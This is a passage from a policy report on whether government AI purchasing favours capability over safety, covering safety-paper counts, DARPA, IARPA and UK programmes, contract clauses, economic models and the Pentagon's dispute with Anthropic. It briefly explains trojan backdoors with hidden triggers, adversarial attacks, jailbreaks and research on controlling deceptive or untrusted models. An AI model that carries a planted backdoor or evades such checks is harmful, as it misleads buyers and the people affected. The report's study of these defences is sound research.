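Vision research as a whole also grew enormously, which makes the fivefold rise less striking. "Data about people" is a broad category, since a program has to detect people whether it is stopping a car from hitting a pedestrian or following a protester. The figures are therefore better evidence of how widely useful the research is for surveillance than of what the researchers intended.

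The patents show even less about who wanted the technology. Shops, advertisers and phone makers all want to recognise people, and a patent that serves them may also serve the police. In the Chinese contract data, Beraja and colleagues could identify the police as the buyer but could not trace the research behind the products. Tracing a police supplier's patents back to the papers they cite would combine the two kinds of record and be a better test than either alone.

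Publications also leave out some of the most relevant work. *Surveillance in the CV Literature*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that they exclude classified research and research that companies keep private. Any count of papers therefore probably understates how much capability and safety research armies and intelligence agencies pay for.

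### Safety's share of AI papers

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) has the longest series, counting all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: AI safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities.

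| Year | Safety papers | Other papers | Safety's share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,692 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,643 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,643 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,950 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,518 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,535 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 11,505 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 10,980 | 8.3% |

Both the amount and the share of safety research rose, fastest after 2023. Over the period, the number of safety papers grew more than a hundredfold, while the number of other papers grew about fourfold. This contradicts the simplest version of the worry, that published safety research is shrinking while states buy more AI.

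*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) found nearly the same curve in a separate count of 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including some on language and ethics. Safety's share rose from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. Silva used a language model to select papers that might concern safety or ethics, then to reread them and drop those that addressed it only in passing. A second model agreed with 98 per cent of the first model's decisions about which papers to keep. The two agreed less on whether safety was a main aim, so the size of the share is less certain than its growth.

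Both counts define safety research narrowly, focusing on highly capable systems and on dangers such as misuse, loss of control and models that pursue the wrong goals. Broader definitions give a higher starting point and slower growth. *Brainrot* (2026) examined leading conferences' papers on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images, and classed about 9 per cent as safety research in 2022 and 12 per cent in 2025. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted 1,178 papers on safety and reliability (12.5 per cent) among 9,439 generative AI papers from five companies and six universities.

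| Count | Research covered | Definition of safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Three machine learning conferences | Narrow | 0.3% (2019) to 8.3% (2026) |
| Silva | Ten conferences | Narrow | 0.5% (2020) to 6.4% (2025) |
| *Brainrot* | Generative AI papers at leading conferences | Broad | 9% (2022) to 12% (2025) |
| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from 11 institutions | Safety and reliability | 12.5% (2020 to March 2025) |

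How much robustness and interpretability research counts as safety depends heavily on the definitions. Silva counts defences against attack as safety when they protect language models or agents, but as reliability when they protect a narrow vision system. Research on how models represent things in general counts as safety, but research explaining a finished model's individual decisions usually does not. Silva's safety figures would therefore exclude a better defence for a face matcher and most of the explanation methods that defence agencies have paid for.

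Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is nevertheless the largest safety topic in both narrow counts, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference series and 761 of Silva's 2,182. This fits poorly with the idea that research moves away from topics that buyers of AI capability have no reason to fund, because interpretability seemed the most likely to lose out. Robustness, or resistance to attack, was the largest topic in the conference series from 2020 to 2022, but interpretability passed it in 2023.

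Work on the most extreme dangers is scarce. Silva found a combined 28 papers in six years on controlling untrusted models, deception by models, tests for dangerous abilities, and biological risk. Much of that research appears outside the main conferences, in preprints, reports and blog posts, so the true amount is larger.

Harms to people from police use of AI mostly fall under ethics, so the ethics figures are most relevant to someone worried mainly about wrongful arrests. Ethics had no comparable boom, staying between 5 and 7 per cent of accepted papers throughout the period Silva studied. Only 11 per cent of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, and none named Black communities, although face analysis systems are documented to have higher error rates for darker-skinned women. Silva argues that the field treats harm to some people as a catastrophe and harm to others as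 mere bias.

Comparisons between countries don't show an obvious link between state demand and neglect of safety either. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety*, which uses a much wider definition, counts 11,829 English-language safety articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024 and 6,772 with Chinese authors. The number published each year grew by 66 per cent in the United States and by 365 per cent in China, where police forces had been buying AI on a large scale. But Chinese research grew quickly in many fields, and these figures don't measure safety's share of all Chinese AI papers.

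### What company laboratories publish

Conferences mix university and company research, and government contracts mostly go to companies. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) identifies 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39 per cent concerned better ways to train models on human feedback, 24 per cent interpretability, 13 per cent robustness and 11 per cent tests for dangerous abilities.

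Delaney and colleagues also asked what a company gains from each kind of work, considering its reputation, its legal obligations and the usefulness of its products. Companies have good reason to train on human feedback because it makes a chatbot both less offensive and more helpful. Three topics had few or no papers and little prospect of stronger commercial incentives: deliberately building small misaligned models to study, risks from AI systems interacting with one another, and designing systems that are safe from the start, for example with mathematical proofs. They expected these topics to progress slowly unless governments, charities or universities paid for the research.

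Their review is now dated, and later counts are less conclusive. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers. The estimated safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. Readers soon pointed out that the count had missed many Anthropic safety posts, which are on a separate site, and that DeepMind publishes a lot of natural science research unrelated to language models.

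Another reader raised a more basic problem. The laboratories rarely publish the work that makes their best models more capable, so safety's share of *published* research is a poor guide to its share of all research. If a company stopped publishing its capability work, safety would make up a larger share of its publications even if its research had not changed. The conference figures have the same bias. If companies withhold more of their capability research now than they did in 2019, that accounts for part of the rise in safety's share, but it cannot explain the rise in the number of safety papers.

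Strauss and colleagues also found that the companies' safety research increasingly concentrates on work done before a model's release, mainly alignment and testing, while attention to problems that arise in use, such as bias, has declined. They found large gaps in research on high-risk settings such as healthcare and finance. Government departments run services in several of these areas, so they might have more reason than most customers to ask for the missing work.

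### State programmes for explanation and robustness

DARPA's Explainable AI programme ran from 2017 to 2021, cost about $75 million, and aimed to make the best models usable in critical work. Eleven teams built systems that could generate explanations for their outputs, and another studied the psychology of explanation. In 2019, halfway through the programme, the three main conferences accepted a total of nine safety papers.

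The programme's leaders reported in 2021 that people preferred a decision with an explanation to a decision alone. But explanations improved people's performance only if the task was hard enough for them to need help, and a complicated explanation could make performance worse. Explanations helped most when the system was wrong. For example, Druce and colleagues used tools from this programme to show that the agent playing the game Amidar had memorised its moves.

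Some of the methods reached ordinary software. The best known is Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the parts of a picture that most influenced a network's answer. Common programming libraries now include it. Its inventors first described it in 2016, before the programme began, but DARPA helped pay for its later development. The programme also collected its teams' software in a free toolkit. Most of these methods explain a decision from outside, and they seem to have had less influence on current research into how language models work internally.

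DARPA's next effort, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), dealt with deliberate attacks. It began around 2020 and lasted about four years. Researchers had shown that a few altered pixels, or a printed patch on a real object, could make a vision system misidentify objects. Defences at the time tended to stop one attack but fail against the next, so DARPA wanted defences that would work against many attacks at once.

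GARD probably did more to improve testing than to improve defences against attacks. Its teams built Armory, a common test bench for comparing defences, and expanded the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free library released by IBM in 2018 that companies can use to attack their own models. In 2024 DARPA passed tools from the programme to the Pentagon's central AI office. No general defence emerged, and the underlying problem persists in jailbreaks of language models.

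IARPA, which had also funded the work on explaining face matchers, launched TrojAI in 2019 to protect against trojans, which are hidden faults that someone plants in a model during training. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger. A road-sign reader might recognise every stop sign except those with a yellow sticker, which it reads as speed limits. Such a model would pass any ordinary acceptance test, so TrojAI is a rare case of a state paying for protection against a fault that a buyer would not notice.

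Teams received sets of clean and poisoned models and built detectors to tell them apart, and the US standards agency, NIST, scored the detectors on new models. Some detectors looked for odd patterns in a model's internal numbers, and others tried to reconstruct the trigger. The tests began with image classifiers and later included language models. A detector trained on known examples may miss a new kind of trojan, so its score is a better guide to performance against familiar attacks than to safety in real use. The sample models and test results are public and have probably helped other researchers more than any single detector has.

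Civilian funders arrived later. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation opened a $20 million programme on safe learning systems, together with the charities Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, announced £8.5 million in 2024 for research on protecting society from AI risks, with first-round grants of up to £200,000 each. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for research on keeping advanced systems under human control. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and had chosen about 60 projects. Part of the money comes from companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, so the UK government is steering private funds as well as its own.

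Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) chose a narrower focus. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024, aims to give AI systems safety guarantees like those engineers expect of a bridge. Researchers write a mathematical model of the setting where the AI will act, such as an electricity grid, and a precise statement of what must never happen there. A "gatekeeper" then checks each of the AI's plans against both and allows it only with a proof that the risk is below a set limit. The guarantee is only as good as the mathematical model, which is a serious weakness wherever people are hard to predict. Still, the programme puts state money into one of the three topics that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect.

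The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised more work of this kind in the United States. It called for a DARPA programme on interpretability, control and robustness, with help from the National Science Foundation and the government's AI testing centre, and for public events at which outsiders would try to break AI systems. The plan argued, much as DARPA had eight years earlier, that developers often cannot explain why a language model gave a certain answer, which makes such models hard to use where lives are at stake. It did not say how much money any of these commitments would receive.

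### The sums set side by side

These programmes suggest that states do not simply neglect safety. Defence and intelligence agencies paid for research on explanation and robustness because they wanted to use the technology, at a time when few conferences accepted such papers under the name of safety. An army has enemies who will try to fool its software, so it has a stronger reason than a shop to care about hostile inputs. Military demand may well have led to more of both kinds of research than private customers would have supported at the time.

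But the amounts are small. The Explainable AI programme cost roughly $19 million a year. In 2018 DARPA announced that it would spend more than $2 billion on AI over several years, and the programme's total cost was less than 4 per cent of that. Some of the rest went to robustness research, including GARD, so safety's share was higher.

Liu and colleagues offer a wider comparison in their table of average annual government budgets for AI.

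| Country | Average annual AI budget |
|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | $6.0 billion |
| United Kingdom | $4.2 billion |
| China | $2.6 billion |
| United States | $1.7 billion |

The American figure leaves out defence, and the totals for other countries may include buildings, computers and training as well as research, so the figures are better for judging scale than for ranking countries. Safeguarded AI and the Alignment Project total £86 million over several years. Even if Britain spent all of it in one year, it would be less than 3 per cent of the country's annual AI budget.

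On these figures, safety's share of state money looks smaller than its share of recent conference papers. The real gap may be smaller, because general research grants also support people who work on safety, and no budget line records this. Private donors also explain part of the gap. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the safety papers counted in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*. But only about 600 of the papers have a confirmed link to any of the safety organisations or funders tracked in the count, and the share with such a link has fallen from five of nine in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026. Most of the growth came from researchers without a confirmed link, and the count does not show who paid them.

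That makes it risky to read a cause into the trend. State spending on AI and safety's share of papers both rose after 2017, but safety papers rose most steeply after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when public concern, company hiring and charitable funding also changed. The publication record is equally consistent with the view that state demand helped safety and the view, based on the small budgets, that safety would have grown even faster if states had asked for more of it.

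Grant competitions could show whether state money changes the direction of research. The Air Force study compared firms just above and just below the cut-off for an award, and a similar comparison might be possible for the Alignment Project, which also turned applicants away. If the rejected researchers moved to capability work while similar researchers with grants stayed in safety, that would be good evidence that the money changed what people worked on. If the rejected researchers found other funding and continued their safety work, the grants would mostly have paid for work that would have happened anyway.

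## What government contracts ask of AI suppliers

Research programmes such as DARPA's show what a few agencies want scientists to study. Many more offices issue contracts for working systems, and the wording of these contracts is the most direct test of the claim that states ask for capability more than for safety. A contract can require a faster system, a safer one or a completed form, and only some of these requirements would lead a supplier to do research.

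### Clauses in state contracts

*How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026), written for the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy research group, sorts 3,771 provisions from 215 AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. The shares below come from the paper, and the averages are calculated from them.

| Type of provision | Share | Average per contract |
|---|---|---|
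| Standard boilerplate, such as indemnity clauses | 77% | 13.5 |
| Transparency, such as audit rights and reporting duties | 5.3% | 0.9 |
| Cybersecurity, such as encryption and notice of breaches | 3.0% | 0.5 |
| Fairness and accountability, such as tests for bias | 2.4% | 0.4 |
| Everything else | 12.3% | 2.2 |

A typical contract therefore has about one provision on transparency, and many must have none on fairness. The categories also differ from the topics of safety research. An audit right lets officials inspect records, but it doesn't require anyone to understand how a model works internally. Encryption protects the data around a model but does little against an input designed to make the model malfunction.

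The count is weaker evidence about capability because it has no category for capability requirements. Standard clauses about floods and lawsuits are not requests for a more capable system. The count also gives a minor clause the same weight as the one that defines the product. Kim and Kesari describe the work as ongoing and do not explain how they classified the provisions. They also have no private contracts for comparison, so the figures cannot show whether states ask for less safety than companies do.

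An omission from a government contract can last for years. The Electronic Privacy Information Center collected a separate set of more than 600 state AI contracts, which lasted seven years on average. More than four in five went through a national purchasing programme in which one state negotiates terms that others can adopt, so a gap in the first contract can spread to dozens of governments.

### Federal purchases

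The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examines how agencies buy AI. GAO staff reviewed 13 purchases by four agencies, covering 44 contracts and agreements, and interviewed the officials involved. They chose the cases for variety, so the results may not hold for federal AI buying in general.

The case closest to the second claim is Maven, a military system that searches imagery for possible targets. Officials told GAO that the Defense Department first funded it without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities as fast as possible. They then found that they could not hold suppliers to account for what they delivered, so they began adding performance measures to later contracts.

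Other agencies wanted assurances but could not get them into a contract. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, was buying a tool to help communities plan for natural hazards. To meet its deadlines, it used an existing contract that gave it no way to require testing after the award. Veterans Affairs officials struggled to write criteria for choosing a supplier because they had too few technical experts. This fits the finding by Decarolis and colleagues that experienced managers matter most while an office is deciding what it needs.

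Agencies get some AI without asking for it. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, acquired maintenance software and found that the supplier had added a chatbot. Nobody had specified how capable or how safe the chatbot should be. In such cases, the supplier's other customers have probably shaped the product more than the government has.

### What cities ask, and what suppliers tell them

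City governments have even less expertise. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 19 employees in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Cost was central to their decisions. IT staff usually checked security, ease of use and fit with existing software, but seldom whether the system worked as advertised, since officials tend to assume that ordinary software does. One team bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of false answers with the supplier.

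Much of the AI used in these cities never went through a formal tender. Employees used free tools, paid for cheap subscriptions with a purchasing card or joined another government's contract. Even excellent safety terms in a city's tenders may therefore cover only a small part of the AI its staff use.

When officials did ask questions, suppliers often withheld details of their training data and declined to give separate accuracy figures for different groups of people. One IT director, whose city had given her the power to reject products, turned one down because the supplier called basic performance figures "proprietary". Elsewhere, purchases often went ahead even though the supplier had failed to meet the city's standards.

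A coalition of local governments adopted a standard form, the AI FactSheet, with 23 questions for suppliers. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, scored 39 completed forms on a three-point scale. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score, for giving little or no relevant information. Twenty-one forms reported no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a performance measure. Suppliers did best at describing what their product was for.

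The interviews help explain why. Suppliers knew that the coalition would publish the forms, and several saw them as advertising. When asked about performance, one supplier reported that its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90 per cent. This is a claim about capability, though the supplier could have answered with evidence of safety. These suppliers had agreed to fill in the form, so suppliers in general may well disclose less.

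### Two sets of federal rules

Since 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, has had rules for how most US federal agencies buy AI. The first set, memorandum M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), included detailed terms for systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits. Contracts were to require evidence that these systems were accurate enough across different groups of people. Suppliers of face recognition were to submit their systems to NIST for testing where practicable. Testing was to begin in the laboratory and continue under working conditions. Agencies were also to make suppliers of any AI system identify possible biases and ways to reduce them.

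In April 2025, her successor replaced this memo with M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), which tells agencies to look for "state-of-the-art AI capabilities" and to avoid depending on a single supplier. Agencies are only "encouraged, where appropriate" to obtain documents that help them give evidence or reasons for a system's output. When the White House (2025) announced the new policy, an official from the federal chief information officer's office blamed slow adoption of AI on unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated purchasing.

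The 2024 and 2025 memos both address safety and capability, and differ most clearly in tone and level of technical detail. The 2024 memo promoted competition and the purchase of up-to-date systems as well as safety. The 2025 memo tells agencies to test products in realistic conditions and, as GAO notes, to keep the data for independent tests away from the supplier. A companion memo covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that affect, for example, people's rights, benefits or safety. According to the National Law Review, agencies must stop using such a system if it falls short of minimum practices.

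The 2025 memo requires contracts to permanently bar suppliers from using an agency's non-public data to train commercial AI unless the agency agrees. Beraja and colleagues found that access to police data in China increased suppliers' commercial output. This benefit probably favours capability more than safety, and US federal contracts that follow the memo should largely prevent it.

Neither memo applies to the intelligence agencies or to AI that is part of a national security system. The rules therefore leave out some of the buyers with the most reason to want powerful AI, whose mistakes could also do the most damage.

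### "Unbiased" models and the draft clause

Newer rules cover the output of language models. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that allows agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. OMB issued guidance in December on writing these principles into contracts. Suppliers can meet much of the guidance by providing documents, such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of the model's design and limits.

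GSA went further in a draft clause published on 6 March 2026, with comments due by 20 March. According to *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026), a guide by the law firm Jenner & Block, the clause would apply both to contractors that sell AI to the government and to those that use it in their work. The draft is evidence of what GSA wanted, but suppliers had not agreed to it.

Several of its terms resemble safety requirements. A system that reasons in steps or looks up documents would have to summarise those steps and link to its sources. The government could test a system at any time, without warning, for bias, truthfulness and safety, and would not have to reveal its questions. If a change to the service materially weakened its safeguards, the contractor would have to report it within seven days of noticing.

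Another term would bar a system from refusing a government request because of the supplier's own discretionary policies, which works against safety as developers usually understand it. Jenner & Block read this as covering a commercial model's standard safeguards and default refusals, although suppliers would not have to retrain the model. A similar disagreement over terms of use lay behind the Pentagon's decision to label the AI developer Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Under the draft, suppliers would have to report weaker safeguards but could not apply some safeguards to the government. Officials might reply that an elected government, not a company, should decide how the state uses its tools. That is a serious argument about authority, but it gives suppliers no reason to make refusals more reliable.

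### The European model clauses

The European Union's terms are closer to a technical specification. A network of public buyers, supported by the European Commission, published model clauses for AI contracts in 2023 and revised them in March 2025. The full version is for systems that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk, and a lighter version is for other systems. Public buyers can use, adapt or ignore the clauses.

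The full version follows the AI Act's list of duties. The supplier must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep logs, make human oversight possible and achieve suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must also help the buyer explain individual decisions, including which factors mattered most and what change in the input would have led to a different result.

On paper, this asks for both of the qualities at issue. In practice, much depends on the level of robustness the buyer writes into the contract, and a city without technical staff may simply accept the supplier's figure. The explanation clause is also easier to meet than it looks. Someone refused a benefit could learn that a slightly lower income would have changed the answer, and the supplier can find this out by varying the input and watching the output, without looking inside the model.

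### Research or paperwork

In *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) suggest how to turn a principle into something a buyer can enforce. "Transparency" becomes a requirement that the system explain its recommendations, which is then written into the tender and tested with real users before the buyer accepts the product. One of their examples is a case-handling system in which staff can override any recommendation and the software records both the advice and the final decision. They have not tried the method on real purchases.

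Most of the proposed terms, and many of those in the American and European documents, call for good design and engineering rather than new knowledge.

| Term | Example | What the supplier would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Description of training data and known limits | The FactSheet and GSA's draft clause | Write down what it already knows |
| Record of advice and human overrides | Abbasi and colleagues' case-handling system | Routine engineering |
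| Accuracy across groups of people | Young's memo | Testing, plus research if the system does badly |
| Summary of the steps behind an answer | GSA's draft clause | Routine engineering, or research if the summary has to match what the model really did |
| Resistance to deliberate attack | The EU's full model clauses | Research, if the required level is beyond current methods |

Whether a contract term leads to research depends on how far it goes beyond what suppliers can already do, and a few words can change that, as the fourth row shows. GSA's draft, as Jenner & Block describe it, requires only a summary of the model's steps. A language model can easily produce a plausible summary, but checking that it is true is an unsolved problem in interpretability.

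Paperwork still has some value, because a supplier that must report accuracy for each group of people has to measure it, and a bad result may embarrass the company into fixing the problem. But if the supplier can answer "proprietary" on the form, it does not have to measure accuracy for each group.

The second claim is therefore fairly well supported for contract terms strong enough to require safety research, which are rare in the American evidence. It is less well supported as a description of what governments deliberately ask for, because many of these buyers specified neither capability nor safety in detail and bought what the market offered.

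### Qualities a contract cannot specify

Officials who care about safety may still fail to buy it. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) studies what happens when a contract is incomplete. Its main example is private prisons, where a contractor can save money by hiring cheaper, less experienced guards, at the risk of more violence.

In their model, a supplier puts effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality. Cost-cutting saves s(e) but does hidden damage d(e), and the other effort raises quality by g(i). With effort measured in money, the best outcome for supplier and buyer together is

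s′(e) − d′(e) = 1 and g′(i) = 1

where the mark ′ means the effect of one more unit of effort. A private contractor instead chooses

s′(e) = 1 and ½g′(i) = 1

The supplier ignores the damage done by cutting costs, because it can make the cuts without asking the buyer and keep all the savings. It also undervalues improvements, because the buyer hasn't agreed in advance to pay for them. The two sides bargain afterwards, and the supplier gets only part of the gain.

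Suppose a supplier can save $100,000 by dropping its tests against unfamiliar attacks, but doing so exposes an agency to an expected loss of $300,000. If the contract does not mention those tests, the supplier drops them. Now suppose a better defence would be worth $1 million to the agency and cost $600,000 to develop. The supplier expects to receive only $500,000 for the defence, so it does not develop one.

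The second problem shrinks when many customers want the same thing. If three agencies wanted the defence, the supplier's half-shares would total $1.5 million, which would make the work profitable. The first problem remains as long as buyers cannot see what testing the supplier does.

Hart and his co-authors asked when a government should do the work itself. A public employee needs approval for cost cuts and gains little from them. This reduces the hidden damage, but it also gives the employee less reason to improve anything. Governments often cannot do AI work in-house. Five of the seven cities that Johnson and colleagues studied could not build their own AI systems, and almost no public agency can train a frontier model.

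### Effort drifts to what the buyer measures

A buyer might measure as much as possible and pay for good results. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, 1991) showed how this can backfire when a job has several parts. If schools pay teachers for test scores, teachers may spend less time encouraging curiosity and clear thinking, which the tests don't measure.

Suppose a supplier works on quality 1, which the buyer can measure, and quality 2, which it cannot. The best reward for each measured unit of quality 1 is

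α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the buyer of a little more of each quality. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each kind of work gets harder as the supplier does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much doing one makes the other harder. The supplier's aversion to risk is r, and σ² is the amount of random error in the measurement.

If luck plays no part, the denominator is 1. Suppose both qualities are worth 1, C₂₂ is 1 and C₁₂ is 0.5. The buyer should then pay 0.5, half of what the measured quality is worth, because a larger reward would draw too much effort away from the unmeasured one. If the unmeasured quality is worth 2, the best reward is zero.

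Capability is usually easier to measure than safety. An agency can count the minutes a product saves or the documents it sorts correctly, but it cannot easily count the attacks that nobody has tried yet. A buyer that values both equally but rewards what it can measure will therefore get more capability and less safety than it wanted.

Yu and colleagues found that most benchmarks test known risks, so safety work can drift towards those risks in the same way. Secret tests, like those in GSA's draft, make it harder to train for particular questions, but they do not help with qualities that no test covers.

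Holmström and Milgrom's result depends on the two kinds of work competing for effort. When work on one quality makes the other easier to improve, C₁₂ is negative and the buyer should reward the measured quality more. This is often true of work on reliability, since a system that makes fewer mistakes is both more useful and safer.

### When the harm falls on someone else

Reliability has another advantage because the buyer suffers when software is unreliable. An agency whose software keeps crashing will complain, withhold payment or change supplier, whereas other failures hurt people who are not party to the contract.

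Michigan's unemployment agency bought a system called MiDAS in 2013, partly to detect fraud. By the end of 2015 it had wrongly accused more than 34,000 people. Kim and Kesari report that 93 per cent of its accusations were false, and that the contract had no meaningful terms on transparency, bias testing or independent audits. They found no such terms in the $78 million contract for MiDAS's replacement either. The state later paid $20 million to settle a class action, but for two years the harm fell mainly on people who had lost their jobs, while the agency had a product that appeared to be catching fraud.

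### Tsoy's model of who pays for safety

Even when customers do bear the cost of accidents, the company that trains the underlying model may do too little about them. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each firm over the fee, after which the firms can add safety training of their own and finally compete for consumers. A firm's cost for each unit it produces is

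c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the amount of safety data the provider uses, k is the amount the firm adds, and a is the cost that would remain with perfect safety training. b is the harm accidents do to the firm, and β determines how fast accidents fall as data grows. ρ is below 1 because the provider's data is less specific to the task than the firm's own, and so less useful.

If the firms do no safety training themselves and pay a flat subscription, the provider chooses

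n = (mφρβbA/λ)^(1/(1+ρβ))

The provider pays for all the safety training but receives only a share φ of the benefit, where φ is its bargaining power on a scale from 0 to 1. As competition among customers becomes very weak, φ becomes the only source of the gap between the amount of safety data the provider uses and the amount that would maximise the total profit of everyone involved. If φ and the parameters ρ and β are all one half, the provider uses about 57 per cent of that profit-maximising amount.

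When the firms train for safety themselves, extra work by the provider replaces some of theirs. Underinvestment by the provider then wastes money without making the final product less safe. Competition also increases safety investment, since firms trying to outdo one another on cost invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. Government agencies mostly do not compete for customers, and many cannot retrain a model, so they lack both protections. Contractors that build government products on someone else's model fit Tsoy's description better.

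The model also shows why providers may neglect harm to outsiders, since only the customer's losses count towards b. If an agency loses nothing when its software accuses an innocent person, b is close to zero for that kind of error, and neither side has a reason to pay to reduce it. Fining the customer would raise b. Moving part of an existing liability from customers to the provider would change nothing, because the provider would raise its fees to match. Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard increases investment, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

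Tsoy considers only smaller errors that become predictably rarer as safety data grows, and leaves out catastrophic risks. A single customer would suffer only a tiny part of the harm from a catastrophe and so would pay very little to prevent one. The shortfall for such risks is therefore probably larger than in the model, and more training data may not reduce them.

### Rivalry between states

Governments may also put capability first because they fear that another country will get ahead. This motive appears in the American purchasing rules. *OMB Issues Memorandum on Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, traces the 2025 memo to a presidential order whose stated aim was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In July 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with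 four leading AI companies to speed up its use of advanced AI.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing to build AGI before arguing against it. Supporters of racing believe that the first country to build AGI could dominate all others. In a race between two countries, each gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. A government that accepts this reasoning will avoid any purchasing rule that might slow its suppliers.

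Supporters also argue that racing need not harm safety research. They say that researchers learn more from studying powerful models than weak ones, and that advanced AI could do some of the safety research itself. If so, government orders for more capable AI also fund safety research indirectly.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that these payoffs leave out the dangers to the winner, such as losing control of the system or provoking a preventive war. If those dangers are large enough, racing is a bad choice even for the country that would win. They also doubt that AGI would bring lasting dominance and point out that a country's decision to race makes its rival more likely to do the same. The disagreement therefore depends on how dangerous a rushed system would be and whether rivals can reach an agreement, neither of which can be determined from purchasing records.

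Armed forces have a practical need for dependable systems, as DARPA's early spending on robustness suggests. A weapon that misidentifies targets can kill the army's own soldiers. The Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons called for realistic tests, including against opponents who adapt. The US Army's Project Linchpin, one of the purchases in GAO's review, included a contract for testing and evaluation as well as the basic infrastructure for AI.

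But dependability in this sense is only part of safety, because a targeting system can do exactly what its operators want and still be dangerous to everyone else. Maven's buyers wanted speed first and added performance requirements later. That order is workable when early mistakes are small enough to correct, but it is much riskier for systems whose first serious failure could be irreversible.

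## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over terms of use

In early 2026 Anthropic refused a contract term that the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, considered essential. The department then tried to cut Anthropic off from all defence business, which went far beyond cancelling a contract. The dispute therefore gives some idea of how much leverage a large buyer has over a frontier developer.

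### From the 2025 awards to the designation

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, as Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). The companies were to develop AI agents for national security work.

Anthropic was already a trusted supplier. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon also had a version called Claude Gov. By January 2026 its terms of use were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but had always prohibited mass surveillance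 of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance with those two limits in place, after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began negotiating over GenAI.mil, the department's new platform for AI tools. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

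Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply-chain risk and stop the department's partners from working with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it.

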